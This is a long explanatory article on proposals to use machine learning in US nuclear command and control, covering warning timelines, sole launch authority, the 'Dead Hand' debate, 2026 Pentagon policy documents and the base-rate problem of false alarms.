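# Machine learning in nuclear command and control: the risks, and the effort to inform policymakers

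## Nuclear command and control, and where machine learning could enter it

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, comprises the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links a government uses to detect an attack, decide on the use of nuclear weapons and send orders to its forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that the American version has about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in orbit. The Department of Defense is replacing many of them, and the Congressional Budget Office expects upkeep and renewal to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. Officials have proposed that parts of the rebuilt system use machine learning, which is software whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing it out as rules.

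People disagree about which tasks in this chain a learned model should be allowed to do, and about who outside the programme offices should know about it. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department and later at the White House, takes a permissive view in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former officials. He calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong and wants the technology used throughout the system, especially for warning and detection, except in the decision to use the weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* addresses how much checking the other uses need. It argues that early warning and advice to decision-makers carry high stakes even when a person makes the final decision. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the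 National Security Council staff, says in the ChinaTalk interview that the way each country builds AI into its military is a well-kept secret.

Whether McGuire's line is in the right place depends on what happens before the President decides, and how fast.

### One warning, from satellite to silo

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, divides NC3 into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes each one. Monitoring means gathering and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces. Planning produces the options for a strike. Decision-making covers the review and consultation around a possible order, and force direction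 covers carrying out the order or stopping it. Force management is the daily work of training crews and keeping weapons ready. These functions would overlap in a real crisis.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes what would happen if a missile left a silo in Russia. Infrared satellites would detect the heat of its engines almost at once, and ground stations would pass the data to three places: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning organisation in Colorado; United States Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which is responsible for US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon.

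The handbook sets a fixed order for how the staff there handle the data. They first collect and report data on the event (surveillance), then combine the sensor data with intelligence (correlation). In the warning step, officers use automated displays and speak to the sensor sites to check that the information is valid. Assessment follows, which is an estimate of how likely it is that an attack is in progress. For North America, this estimate rests on sensor data and the personal judgement of NORAD's commander.

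All four steps involve a procedure called dual phenomenology, in which two independent sources that work on different physical principles confirm an attack. Satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so something that fools one would not necessarily fool the other. Confirmation takes time because a radar can't detect a missile until it comes within range. The five main US warning radars reach about 3,000 miles and could identify an intercontinental missile roughly 10 minutes after launch, depending on where it started. The President might hear of the attack well before that, based on satellite data alone, and could decide how to respond before any radar data arrived.

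How the news reaches the President depends on its urgency. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander whom Knight-Boyle interviewed, describes a graduated process in which officers bring in increasingly senior people and reach the President last. In a sudden massive attack, the duty officers would probably skip the intermediate steps. The President joins an emergency conference from wherever he is, perhaps a bunker under the White House or a car, and hears an assessment from military leaders. Once they begin discussing strike options, the Pentagon command centre convenes a more formal decision conference.

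The options, which planners write long in advance, are in a book that an officer carries near the President at all times. The President issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails, and the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn it into narrower instructions. Planners then match weapons to targets, and lawyers review the result. STRATCOM revises the plans constantly as targets appear or vanish. Jimmy Carter found the book too dense to use in a hurry, so officials cut it down to something that a later military aide likened to a breakfast menu. If none of the options fits, STRATCOM can build a new one during the crisis. It can do this fairly quickly for a few weapons, but there would be no time to plan a strike using hundreds of weapons with entirely new objectives.

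After choosing a plan, the President reads out a code from a card, which proves his identity but does not launch anything. The command centre then converts his order into an encrypted message of reportedly about 150 characters, containing the plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons, and can send it within a minute. Crews compare the message's authentication codes with those on a sealed card in their safe. Land-based missiles can leave their silos about two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarines can launch theirs after about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles after launch.

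These figures fit together badly for anyone who wants to think. A second brief by the Congressional Research Service, on the authority to launch, puts the flight time from Russian territory at around 30 minutes, and at perhaps half that for missiles from submarines near the US coast. Take the 30-minute case. If radar confirmation comes at minute 10, and the order needs about three minutes to get missiles out of the ground, some 17 minutes remain. Out of those must come the assessment, the call to the President, the briefing and the authentication. Some analysts therefore estimate that he would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information, review his options and choose. (Most of the public minute counts come from outside government. Knight-Boyle takes several from a 2019 reconstruction by Bruce Blair for the disarmament group Global Zero.)

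The deadline applies only if the President wants to launch before the attacking warheads land, and he may choose to wait. Submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, and bombers can take off early and still turn back. Defenders of the option to launch before impact argue that having both choices strengthens deterrence, and that no President would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. Critics, concerned about false alarms like those of the Cold War, would rather remove the option and the time pressure it creates. A President who wanted to use nuclear weapons first would not face this deadline, and Kehler says the officers who took that call would start by asking what was going on.

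### One person's order, and two demands on the system

Only the President can order the use of US nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service treats this sole authority as inherent in the constitutional role of commander in chief. Knight-Boyle describes it more as a policy tradition that the Constitution legally supports, and dates its first written form to a 1948 National Security Council paper. Either way, the President does not need the agreement of Congress or the military. General Mark Milley, as Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described himself as part of the chain of communication but not the chain of command. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. The crew in a missile bunker cannot judge why the launch message was sent.

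So one person decides, based on a summary of what the sensors, analysts and planners produce. No other official has to reach the same conclusion independently before the forces act.

The system must meet two competing demands, which Cortino and Murphy describe as the "always/never" requirement. The forces must always be able to carry out a launch order from the President, even after nuclear weapons have hit the United States, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the President's authority.

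The "always" requirement is the reason for the backups. If the fixed command centres are destroyed, aircraft take over, and one type can itself launch land-based missiles. STRATCOM also tests whether the system meets this requirement. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a STRATCOM instruction under which the reliability of command and control is measured separately, down to the crews' procedures. The "never" requirement is the reason for the locks, the sealed codes and the pairs of officers who must turn their keys together. It is also part of the reason for sole authority, which *Who Can Start Nuclear War* (Dumbacher) counts among the measures that keep a rogue commander from starting a war.

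Missile launch crews show how engineers balanced "always" against "never". Five crews of two officers control a squadron of 50 missiles, and a launch takes the "votes" of two crews. No crew can launch alone, but the missiles would still launch if three crews refused. Any new component, including a learned model, shifts this balance. Adjusting a model to detect more real launches helps with "always", but the same adjustment often cannot also help it reject false alarms, as "never" requires.

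### Rules, learned models and language models

Computers have been used in nuclear command and control since at least the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defence system linked its control centres through one of the first computer networks. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, notes that automation and basic forms of AI have been part of nuclear weapons systems for decades, and points to Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand" system that Russia still uses, as a sign of how far automation can go. The kind of software available has changed, and "AI in NC3" can mean three different things.

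Rule-based software does what its authors wrote down. A warning system might raise an alert whenever a heat source stays above a set brightness for a set number of seconds and moves in a certain way (an invented rule, but of the right type). Planning has its own written-out arithmetic. The handbook defines damage expectancy, the chance that a weapon does the required damage to its target, as a product:

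DE = PD × WSR × PLS × PTP

Here PD is the probability of sufficient damage if the weapon arrives and detonates, WSR is the reliability of the weapon system in tests, PLS is the probability that it survives an enemy strike before launch, and PTP is the probability that it gets through the defences. If every factor is given an illustrative value of 0.9, the result is about 0.66. Planners may disagree about the inputs, but anyone can check the multiplication. Falcone (2019) explains in *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* that a rule-based program is limited to the situations its designers imagined, and nobody can list every situation that could arise in war.

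A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from examples. Falcone, a US Navy officer, illustrates this with radiology. Experts label a large set of scans as cancerous or healthy. The program classifies the scans, a feedback component compares its answers with the experts', and the program adjusts itself to do better on the next ones. In deep learning, the variety behind most recent progress, many layers of simple computing units extract the useful features from the raw image, so no human has to specify them. A missile-warning system would learn from satellite recordings instead, some of launches and some of other hot or bright things. The finished model is a large set of numbers. It returns a label, usually with a score, but contains no line of code that explains why it chose that label.

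Language models are also machine-learning systems, but they are trained on vast amounts of text and produce text, such as a summary of intelligence reports or a draft plan with reasons. Engineers can score a missile classifier by counting its errors on recordings where they know the correct answer. A page of advice is much harder to score, and it takes the same form as a human staff officer's work. The Federation of American Scientists' memo says that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, and it predicts that decision-support tools will follow as confidence in the technology grows.

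### Where a model could go

Falcone proposes applying deep learning to sensor data to identify false tracks, which are apparent missiles that do not exist. One of his reasons is that operators look less carefully at each track when the system keeps reporting false ones, though he admits his evidence for this is anecdotal. He would also use models to combine data on an adversary's mobile launchers, and to advise the President and senior advisers by assessing both sides' forces and the likely damage. Rautenbach adds the detection of launch preparations. Other entries in the table, including network defence and message handling, are based on what the parts of the system do.

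| Task | What goes in | What comes out | How near to a launch decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Raw infrared or radar data | A track with a label, missile or not, and perhaps a score | Several steps away, but only minutes |
| Data fusion | Tracks from satellites and radars, plus intelligence | A single account of the event, with likely launch and impact points | Very near: the attack assessment rests on it |
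| Intelligence analysis | Images, signals, reports on foreign forces | Launcher locations, signs of launch preparations, summaries | Days away in peacetime; near in a crisis, when it affects how officers read a warning |
| Planning of options | Presidential guidance, target data, available weapons | Draft options, damage estimates, rankings | Far in peacetime; one step away when STRATCOM builds an option mid-crisis |
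| Network defence | Traffic and activity logs from NC3 computers | Intrusion alerts, or automatic blocking | Indirect, unless it acts on a link that carries warnings or orders |
| Maintenance | Test results, repair records, simulations of ageing warheads | Fault forecasts, repair schedules | Far |
| Message handling | Status reports, conference traffic, orders | Messages sorted, formatted and routed | Near on both sides: it carries the assessment in and the order out |
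| Launch decision | All of the above | A recommendation to launch, or the order itself | It is the decision |

McGuire draws the line just above the table's bottom row, while the memo's ranking cuts across the rows. The memo puts modelling how warheads age at the low end, although even there a poorly secured model could leak weapons data, and puts early warning and decision support near the top. Given the timeline above, the memo's approach is more convincing. A President with under 10 minutes to decide sees an assessment and a menu of options, not radar returns. A model that helped produce the assessment or the menu has already influenced his choice, even if the choice remains fully his. The 2022 US pledge to keep a human in the loop partly reflects this, since it covers actions critical to "informing" the President's decision as well as executing it. The wording does not make clear how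 far back along the chain "informing" reaches.

McGuire has a point about the blanket slogan. A ban on AI anywhere in NC3 would restrict repair scheduling as strictly as attack assessment, and it would rule out tools that might remove false tracks from the screen before they reached a conference.

The uses in the top rows of the table are also the ones outsiders are least likely to notice. A launch order from a machine would cause a public scandal, but a new classifier in a warning radar could arrive as a software upgrade, and the Space Force already upgrades these radars periodically. Responsibility for the roughly 250 systems is spread across the military services, the commands and other parts of the Defense Department. Congress funds the systems and holds hearings. The Nuclear Weapons Council endorses military requirements for the arsenal and approves trade-offs. Its members come from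 the Defense and Energy Departments and know nuclear policy, operations and weapons production, but according to the memo, none of them has a job focused on AI. The memo proposes adding the Pentagon's chief AI office and its advanced research agency, DARPA.

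## What the Department of Defense wants from machine learning, and its own rules

In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, who led STRATCOM until 2025, said that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*. ("Decision advantage" is a military term for understanding a situation and choosing a response faster or better than an opponent.) He expected AI to help combine conventional and nuclear capabilities, and he stressed the need for a human decision.

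His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has similarly spoken of using "data advantage, for decision advantage, for warfighting advantage". Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* reports that at STRATCOM's annual Deterrence Symposium he said the Pentagon was replacing its nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers, modernising NC3, and integrating AI and autonomous systems. He listed NC3 and AI separately, so this was not an announcement that AI is going into NC3.

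These statements give a direction but little detail about which tasks a model would do or why it would do them better. People outside the command have argued the case more fully, and some of the best evidence for it comes from a writer who opposes automated launch.

### The case for adoption

Much of NC3 dates from the Cold War, when its designers could assume that Soviet missiles would launch from deep inside Soviet territory and leave time to react. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, cites a study by the retired Air Force general David Deptula and two co-authors, who found that the system had suffered benign neglect because people take communications equipment for granted. Lowther, a deterrence specialist who helped design courses on NC3 for the Air Force, doubts that newer versions of the same components would be fast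 enough.

Old equipment is a reason to buy new equipment, and a new computer can run ordinary rule-based software. What connects age to machine learning is timing. The department is choosing systems that may have to last as long as the ones they replace, and it would probably cost more to add a learned model later than to plan for one now. (Critics can use the same fact to argue for settling the rules first.)

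The volume of data is a better argument for machine learning. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) reports that in 2014 the US Navy was using as little as 5 percent of the data its sensors collected, and that only about a fifth of what analysts could retrieve was relevant to their task. As early as 1966, the CIA's inspector general concluded that incoming material was overwhelming the agency's analysts.

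O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, gives a nuclear example. In 1962 American intelligence photographed the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship, loading at a naval base on the Kola Peninsula that stored nuclear warheads and rarely saw civilian ships. Later photographs showed it unloading in Cuba, shortly before the missile crisis. Together, the pictures were strong evidence that warheads had reached the island. Analysts connected them only in January 1963, after the crisis, and in the meantime American military leaders had been planning to bomb and invade Cuba. With software that matched the two sightings within minutes, those leaders could have learned that an invasion force might face nuclear weapons.

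The story is persuasive, but it is told with hindsight. A tool that links two photographs of one ship will also link many ships, trucks and trains that don't matter, and we can't know from this example how many false leads the analysts would have had to discard. Still, people doing this kind of work have time to check the output.

Another problem is what Lowther calls "attack time compression". As weapons get faster or harder to see, less time is left to detect an attack, decide and send orders. The strongest argument for machine learning here is a humane one, that software could give the President more time by processing infrared data and assembling a briefing more quickly. But a model can shorten only the staff work, not the wait for radar confirmation. If officers skip that wait because the satellite assessment arrives sooner, they gain time but lose the radar evidence.

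Cyber defence is perhaps the least disputed use. AI has become very good at finding flaws in code. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic disclosed this ability in its model Claude Mythos, and that experts soon concluded that other developers, including some in China, had similar tools or would have them shortly. Defenders will therefore face attackers who use such tools, whether or not they use them themselves. The work can also be done on copies of the software, separate from live warning systems.

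Finally, Lowther complains that his critics expect AI to be perfect before it replaces anyone, even though officers make mistakes because of stress, groupthink and bias. He thinks the United States has avoided nuclear disaster by layering safeguards around fallible people, and that it could do the same with AI.

That standard is fair but hard to apply to machine learning models. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) notes that people generally can't follow the internal operations of such models. A commander can ask an analyst why she thinks a track is a missile, but can't get a useful explanation from a classifier by asking it.

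### The "dead hand" proposal

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) took the argument about time much further in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, published that August. They suggested that the United States might need an AI-based system that detects an attack, selects a response and orders it. Lowther then worked at a research institute in Louisiana, and Curtis McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel, was an associate dean at the Air Force Institute of Technology. The proposal was not department policy, and the article carries a note that the views are the authors' alone.

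The name comes from the Soviet Perimeter system. Accounts differ on how much of the launch decision it leaves to people. According to a later article in War on the Rocks, the online magazine that published the whole exchange, Perimeter would pass launch authority to a lower-level official if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the Soviet leadership. Lowther and McGiffin, drawing on David Hoffman's history, say it was ultrafast and automated once the leaders had switched it on.

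Lowther and McGiffin reason that an enemy is deterred because it believes the United States will detect an attack and retaliate. Soviet bombers would have needed hours to arrive, and missiles cut that time to half an hour or less. The two argue that hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, and cruise missiles that are hard to detect on radar could now cut it to almost nothing. An enemy might then think it could destroy the command system before any order to retaliate went out.

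They list four ways to respond:

- Build a second-strike force that can absorb a surprise attack, for instance by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. The country would have to accept the deaths from the first strike, and perhaps the loss of its leaders.
- Improve intelligence about an enemy's preparations and adopt a policy of striking first when an attack looks imminent. The authors themselves call this antithetical to American values.
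- Place missiles near the adversary so that its leaders face the same time pressure and agree to negotiate. This fails if one nuclear power, such as China, refuses.
- Hand the sequence to AI. The President would decide in advance what response each kind of attack should get, and the machine would then detect an attack, pick the matching response and direct it.

The authors say the last option goes beyond Perimeter because the machine would assess the incoming attack itself, rather than being triggered when the leaders fall silent. They concede that a program can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly, but nobody can practise nuclear war that way. They expect AI to ease the time problem only "to a small degree", and they write that their main concern is not which option the country chooses.

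O'Brien replied less than a month later, disputing both halves of the argument. On the weapons, he points out that Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it would give the President more warning, though less information about where it will land. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could wreck a port but couldn't reach STRATCOM's headquarters, which is inland in Nebraska. He concedes that cruise missiles fired at Washington from submarines are a real danger, and have been for decades. He thinks Russia built the new weapons to get through American missile defences, which is how Vladimir Putin described them.

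The shortest strike time in the original article supports O'Brien's argument more than the article's own. The article quotes a RAND engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers roughly 350 miles in six minutes, so the engineer is describing a launch from close to the American coast. That is frightening for anyone in Washington, but American submarines at sea could still retaliate.

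The remaining problem is ensuring that, after a surprise attack on the capital, someone with legal authority is alive and can reach the surviving forces. This is narrower than the problem of the President having no time. O'Brien proposes solutions that don't require a machine to decide whether an attack is real: mobile command posts, backup infrastructure, an aerial-refuelling capability for Air Force One, or sealed letters of instruction aboard submarines (a British practice).

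On automation, O'Brien's first concern is unreliable data. Before a crisis, an adversary has every reason to feed false information to American sensors. Once fighting begins, the sensors and their data links become targets and start to fail. A Go program always has the position of every stone, but a launch system would have to determine whether a satellite had gone silent because of a nuclear attack, a conventional attack or a fault. If designers make the system react readily to ambiguous data, it may start a war by mistake, and if they make it tolerate lost and contradictory data, it loses much of the speed that was the reason for automating. O'Brien wants AI to aid decisions but never make them.

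The proposal also drew wider attention. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summarised it as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther complained in October that critics had attacked a straw man. His complaint had some merit, because AI was one of four options and he said the article's title was deliberately provocative. But Field's summary fits what the article says about the AI option, in which the machine would detect, choose and direct.

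*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published five years later in War on the Rocks by the same two authors, gives a more detailed design. Soon after taking office, the President would go through a set of attack scenarios with his advisers and choose a response to each. The article notes that Presidents do not currently take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a President's first practice would be a real attack. The system would store his choices and run in one of two modes. In manual mode, it would process warning data faster and, during the emergency conference, show him the response closest to his earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a scenario and order the response itself. A President could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy that he had done so.

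Several algorithms of different design would assess each piece of data, and the system would pass the result on only if they all agreed. Otherwise a person would step in. Lowther and McGiffin compare this to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. The comparison holds only if the algorithms make different mistakes, and they may well make the same ones if they learn from the same recordings of launches.

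The matching step looks even weaker. A real attack, such as one missile launched by accident or a strike on a single base during a conventional war, may resemble none of the scenarios. In automatic mode the system would still pick the "closest" response, whereas human planners at STRATCOM can at least notice that nothing in the book fits and write a new option. Manual mode is different, and deserves more attention than it has received. It is a form of decision support, which both STRATCOM commanders favour, and even the most cautious President might want a record of what he thought before the alarm went off. It is unclear whether seeing that record would steady him or just anchor him to his earlier judgment.

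### What is in use, and what is only proposed

By the summer of 2026, the department's main priorities for AI were planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It had used AI in recent operations in Iran to support intelligence analysis and planning. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that nuclear operations are one concern among many for the Pentagon and are "clearly taking a back seat" for now. They name one nuclear-related area where work has continued, the cybersecurity of NC3.

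Both have studied this question for years, so their judgement carries weight, but it is an assessment by outside analysts, not an inventory. The same is true of the Federation of American Scientists' statement that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI. The two commanders' speeches are official evidence of an ambition. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate covers all of NC3 and does not show how much will go to machine learning.

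Much of the rest is inference, though some of it gets repeated as fact. Lowther and McGiffin mention a DARPA programme that tries to make sense of events by fitting them into larger patterns. They use it to illustrate how an AI-based command system might work, which doesn't show that DARPA intended it for nuclear command. They later suggest that algorithms trained on the data warning systems already collect should read infrared signatures, but this doesn't show that the department plans to do so.

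"Taking a back seat" also describes priorities, and a tool can reach nuclear staff without being a nuclear priority. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, signed on 5 June 2026, ordered agencies to make AI technologies available across the national security enterprise for several missions "where possible". It also gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to begin exchanging data and models for common uses. A summarising tool that the department buys for conventional planners could therefore reach a STRATCOM analyst without involving any nuclear programme office. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but AI is more likely to reach nuclear staff this way than through a project with "nuclear" in its title, and Congress would find it harder to spot in a budget.

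### The 2022 commitment

The most directly relevant rule is the Biden administration's pledge, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions. The pledge is a policy statement, so it binds officials only as long as an administration keeps it, and a new review could replace it.

It is hard to establish whether the commitment in the 2022 review still stands, though the broad principle has support. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) sees a growing international consensus that AI must never supplant human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch, and cites the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024. Congress has also taken up human control in the annual defence act. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report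 carried by NDTV, that the department ensures a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The official was speaking about military operations in general and did not mention the 2022 review or nuclear weapons.

Trump's memorandum of the same month neither repeats nor cancels the commitment. The commitment probably survives as inherited policy, though it is weaker than if the current administration had restated it. The part most at risk is the word "informing". Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that a person should order a launch, and the Pentagon could keep only that part of the commitment and still say it had a human in the loop.

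The commitment also has critics on the other side. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argues that AI-enabled decision support creates new paths to nuclear escalation, and that none of the main efforts to reduce the risks of military AI adequately addresses them.

### Directive 3000.09 and its overdue update

The department's best-known rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which dates from 2012. It governs how the department develops and fields autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as "appropriate" is decided case by case, and campaigners want a stricter standard of meaningful human control.

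The department reissued the directive in January 2023 with its core unchanged, as Garamone (2023) reported for the department in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, called the edits relatively minor and said that the department's ten-year schedule for renewing directives had prompted them. He also told reporters, in remarks that Breaking Defense published, that the directive bans no particular weapon and does not cover science and technology work.

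For nuclear command, the more important limit is that the directive, as its title says, is about weapon systems. A classifier that labels infrared tracks, or a language model that drafts a summary for an emergency conference, does not fire anything. On an ordinary reading it falls outside the rule, even though it may do more to shape a launch decision than the guidance computer in a missile. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues for treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. It is about conventional warfare, but the same reasoning applied to NC3 might bring attack assessment under the directive, and at least some of that software would then need a formal review before anyone used it.

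Others would change less. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours an update. Tan says the Pentagon is pushing AI into weapons while people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

In the June memorandum, Trump gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to issue an update, which set the deadline at 3 September 2026, and ordered a review every year after that. The new version was still pending when Tan wrote in late July, and by early October there was no public report that the department had issued it. The department may have met the deadline without announcing it, but outsiders have only the 2023 text to go by until a new version appears.

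### A memorandum that never mentions nuclear weapons

The June memorandum is the Trump administration's main instruction on AI in national security. It has seven sections and is addressed to the secretaries of defence and energy, among others. It does not mention nuclear weapons, so readers have to infer any rule on AI in nuclear command from its general language.

Some of that language would help, such as the requirement that agencies ensure the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the conditions a system was meant for, which is a demanding but sensible test for a warning model. Controllability means that people can monitor the system and correct it. Trump also ordered officials to produce standard methods for testing AI and a strategy for managing its risks, both within 120 days, and called for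 an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

He also requires AI systems to respect the chain of command, which the memorandum defines as a succession of individuals. One could read this as barring machines from making launch decisions, since a machine is not an individual in the chain. Lowther and McGiffin could answer that their automatic mode carries out a choice the President has already made. The memorandum doesn't settle this question and was probably not written to address it.

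But the memorandum's stated aim is to speed up adoption and remove "unnecessary barriers". It rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, a Biden-era directive, and its "associated guidance", so any limits on nuclear uses in that guidance lapsed too. A classified annex on sensitive issues was due within 90 days. It could include rules for nuclear command, which the public and most of Congress would have no way to judge.

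Trump also wants to prevent any company from disabling or altering an AI system on which the military depends. This follows a dispute, recounted by Klare, in which Anthropic insisted during contract negotiations in February 2026 that the Pentagon not use its Claude models to govern autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. The government has good reason for its position, because a supplier that could switch off part of NC3 would itself be a danger. But the position also means that vendors' usage terms will offer little protection if the government's rules turn out to be weak.

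Observers disagree about the direction of policy. EPIC, a privacy organisation, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the administration pays only lip service to civil liberties. Klare sees a more cautious turn, citing the testing requirements and a separate order from the same week that lets developers voluntarily submit advanced models for government review. They are looking at different things. The June text adds restraints compared with the administration's first moves in 2025. The comparison with the Biden framework matters more for nuclear command, and there the text replaces known rules with ones that officials have yet to write.

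### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the department also approved, without telling the public, a new version of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which the armed forces decide what to strike. Bloomberg reporters reviewed the document and revealed it in June. The new version is unclassified, but the latest edition available to the public dates from 2018.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as human in the loop, meaning that a person initiates an action. It anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future wars and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere, the text cautions against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and says commanders are responsible for the effects of strikes whatever tools they use. It calls for clear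 ethical guidelines but does not provide them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

This doctrine concerns targeting in general, and Bloomberg's report does not mention nuclear weapons. The new chapter should not be read as permission for an AI to initiate a nuclear strike, which only the President can order. The chapter describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular system.

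Conventional and nuclear work are not fully separate, however. Cotton wanted AI because it could help integrate the two, and planners draw on overlapping intelligence about the same adversaries. If the armed forces come to treat a person's role as monitoring what a machine has started, officers may bring that habit to nuclear posts, where the 2022 commitment sets a stricter rule.

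## False alarms about events that almost never happen

Officers who monitor a warning system have to decide how much to trust an alarm. That depends on both the detector's accuracy and the base rate, which is how likely an attack is before considering the alarm. For a nuclear attack, the base rate is so low that even a very accurate detector can be wrong nearly every time it signals one.

### What one alarm is worth

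Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, shows how to combine an alarm with the base rate. In its odds form, with the vertical bar meaning "given", it is:

P(attack | alarm) / P(no attack | alarm) = [P(attack) / P(no attack)] × [P(alarm | attack) / P(alarm | no attack)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack once the alarm has sounded. The prior odds, P(attack) / P(no attack), are the same ratio before the alarm. The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, the probability that the alarm sounds when there is an attack divided by the probability that it sounds when there isn't.

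Nobody knows the true daily chance of a nuclear attack, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way on a given day is 1 in 1,000,000. Suppose also that a detector catches 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. The likelihood ratio for an alarm is 0.999 / 0.0001, or 9,990. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 1 to 999,999 gives posterior odds of about 0.01, so if the alarm sounds, the probability of an attack is about 1%.

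A million days would contain about one attack and about 100 false alarms, so when an officer hears an alarm, it is almost certainly false.

Catching more attacks would barely change this, because a detector that never missed would have a likelihood ratio of 10,000 instead of 9,990. In an article for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, Saltini imagines a war over Taiwan in 2029 in which American officers trust a deep-learning warning model because it has correctly detected every previous test launch. The model then reports a barrage of submarine-launched missiles that doesn't exist, and the United States launches a counterattack. The officers could learn very little from the earlier detections about how often the model gives false alarms.

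The prior probability of an attack matters just as much, and it changes with events. If officers in a severe crisis put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 1,000, the same single alarm raises it to about 91%. They would be right to take the alarm more seriously, but the 1 in 1,000 is a political judgement, and any error in it makes the 91% wrong too. A crisis may also bring more exercises and missile movements, which could raise the false-alarm rate just when officers are most inclined to believe an alarm.

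The real American system was much noisier than the invented detector. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), counted the conferences at which command posts examined possible warnings. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine conferences and 78 about detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. Four times in 1979 and 1980, officers held a higher-level threat assessment conference, which brings in people as senior as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. These occurred about once every five months, and none involved an attack. Nobody had ever convened the highest-level conference, which includes the President.

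### Two sensors and one model

Dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming a satellite warning by radar, helps greatly with this problem. In the invented example, the odds of an attack after the satellite alarm are 0.01, and these become the prior odds for the radar alarm. If the radar is as accurate as the satellite and its errors are independent, multiplying 0.01 by the likelihood ratio of 9,990 gives odds of about 100 to 1. The second alarm therefore raises the probability of an attack from about 1% to about 99%.

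"Independent" has an exact meaning here. On a day without an attack, a false alarm from the satellite must not make a false alarm from the radar any more likely. The benefit shrinks quickly when this condition fails:

| If the satellite gives a false alarm, the chance that the radar does too | Probability of an attack after both alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (independent errors) | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
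| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| Certain (errors coincide completely) | 1% |

In the bottom row, the radar alarm follows the satellite alarm whether or not there is an attack, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds no evidence of one. The row for 1 in 100 is more worrying in practice, because an overlap that small would be easy to miss but still reduces near-certainty of an attack to about even odds.

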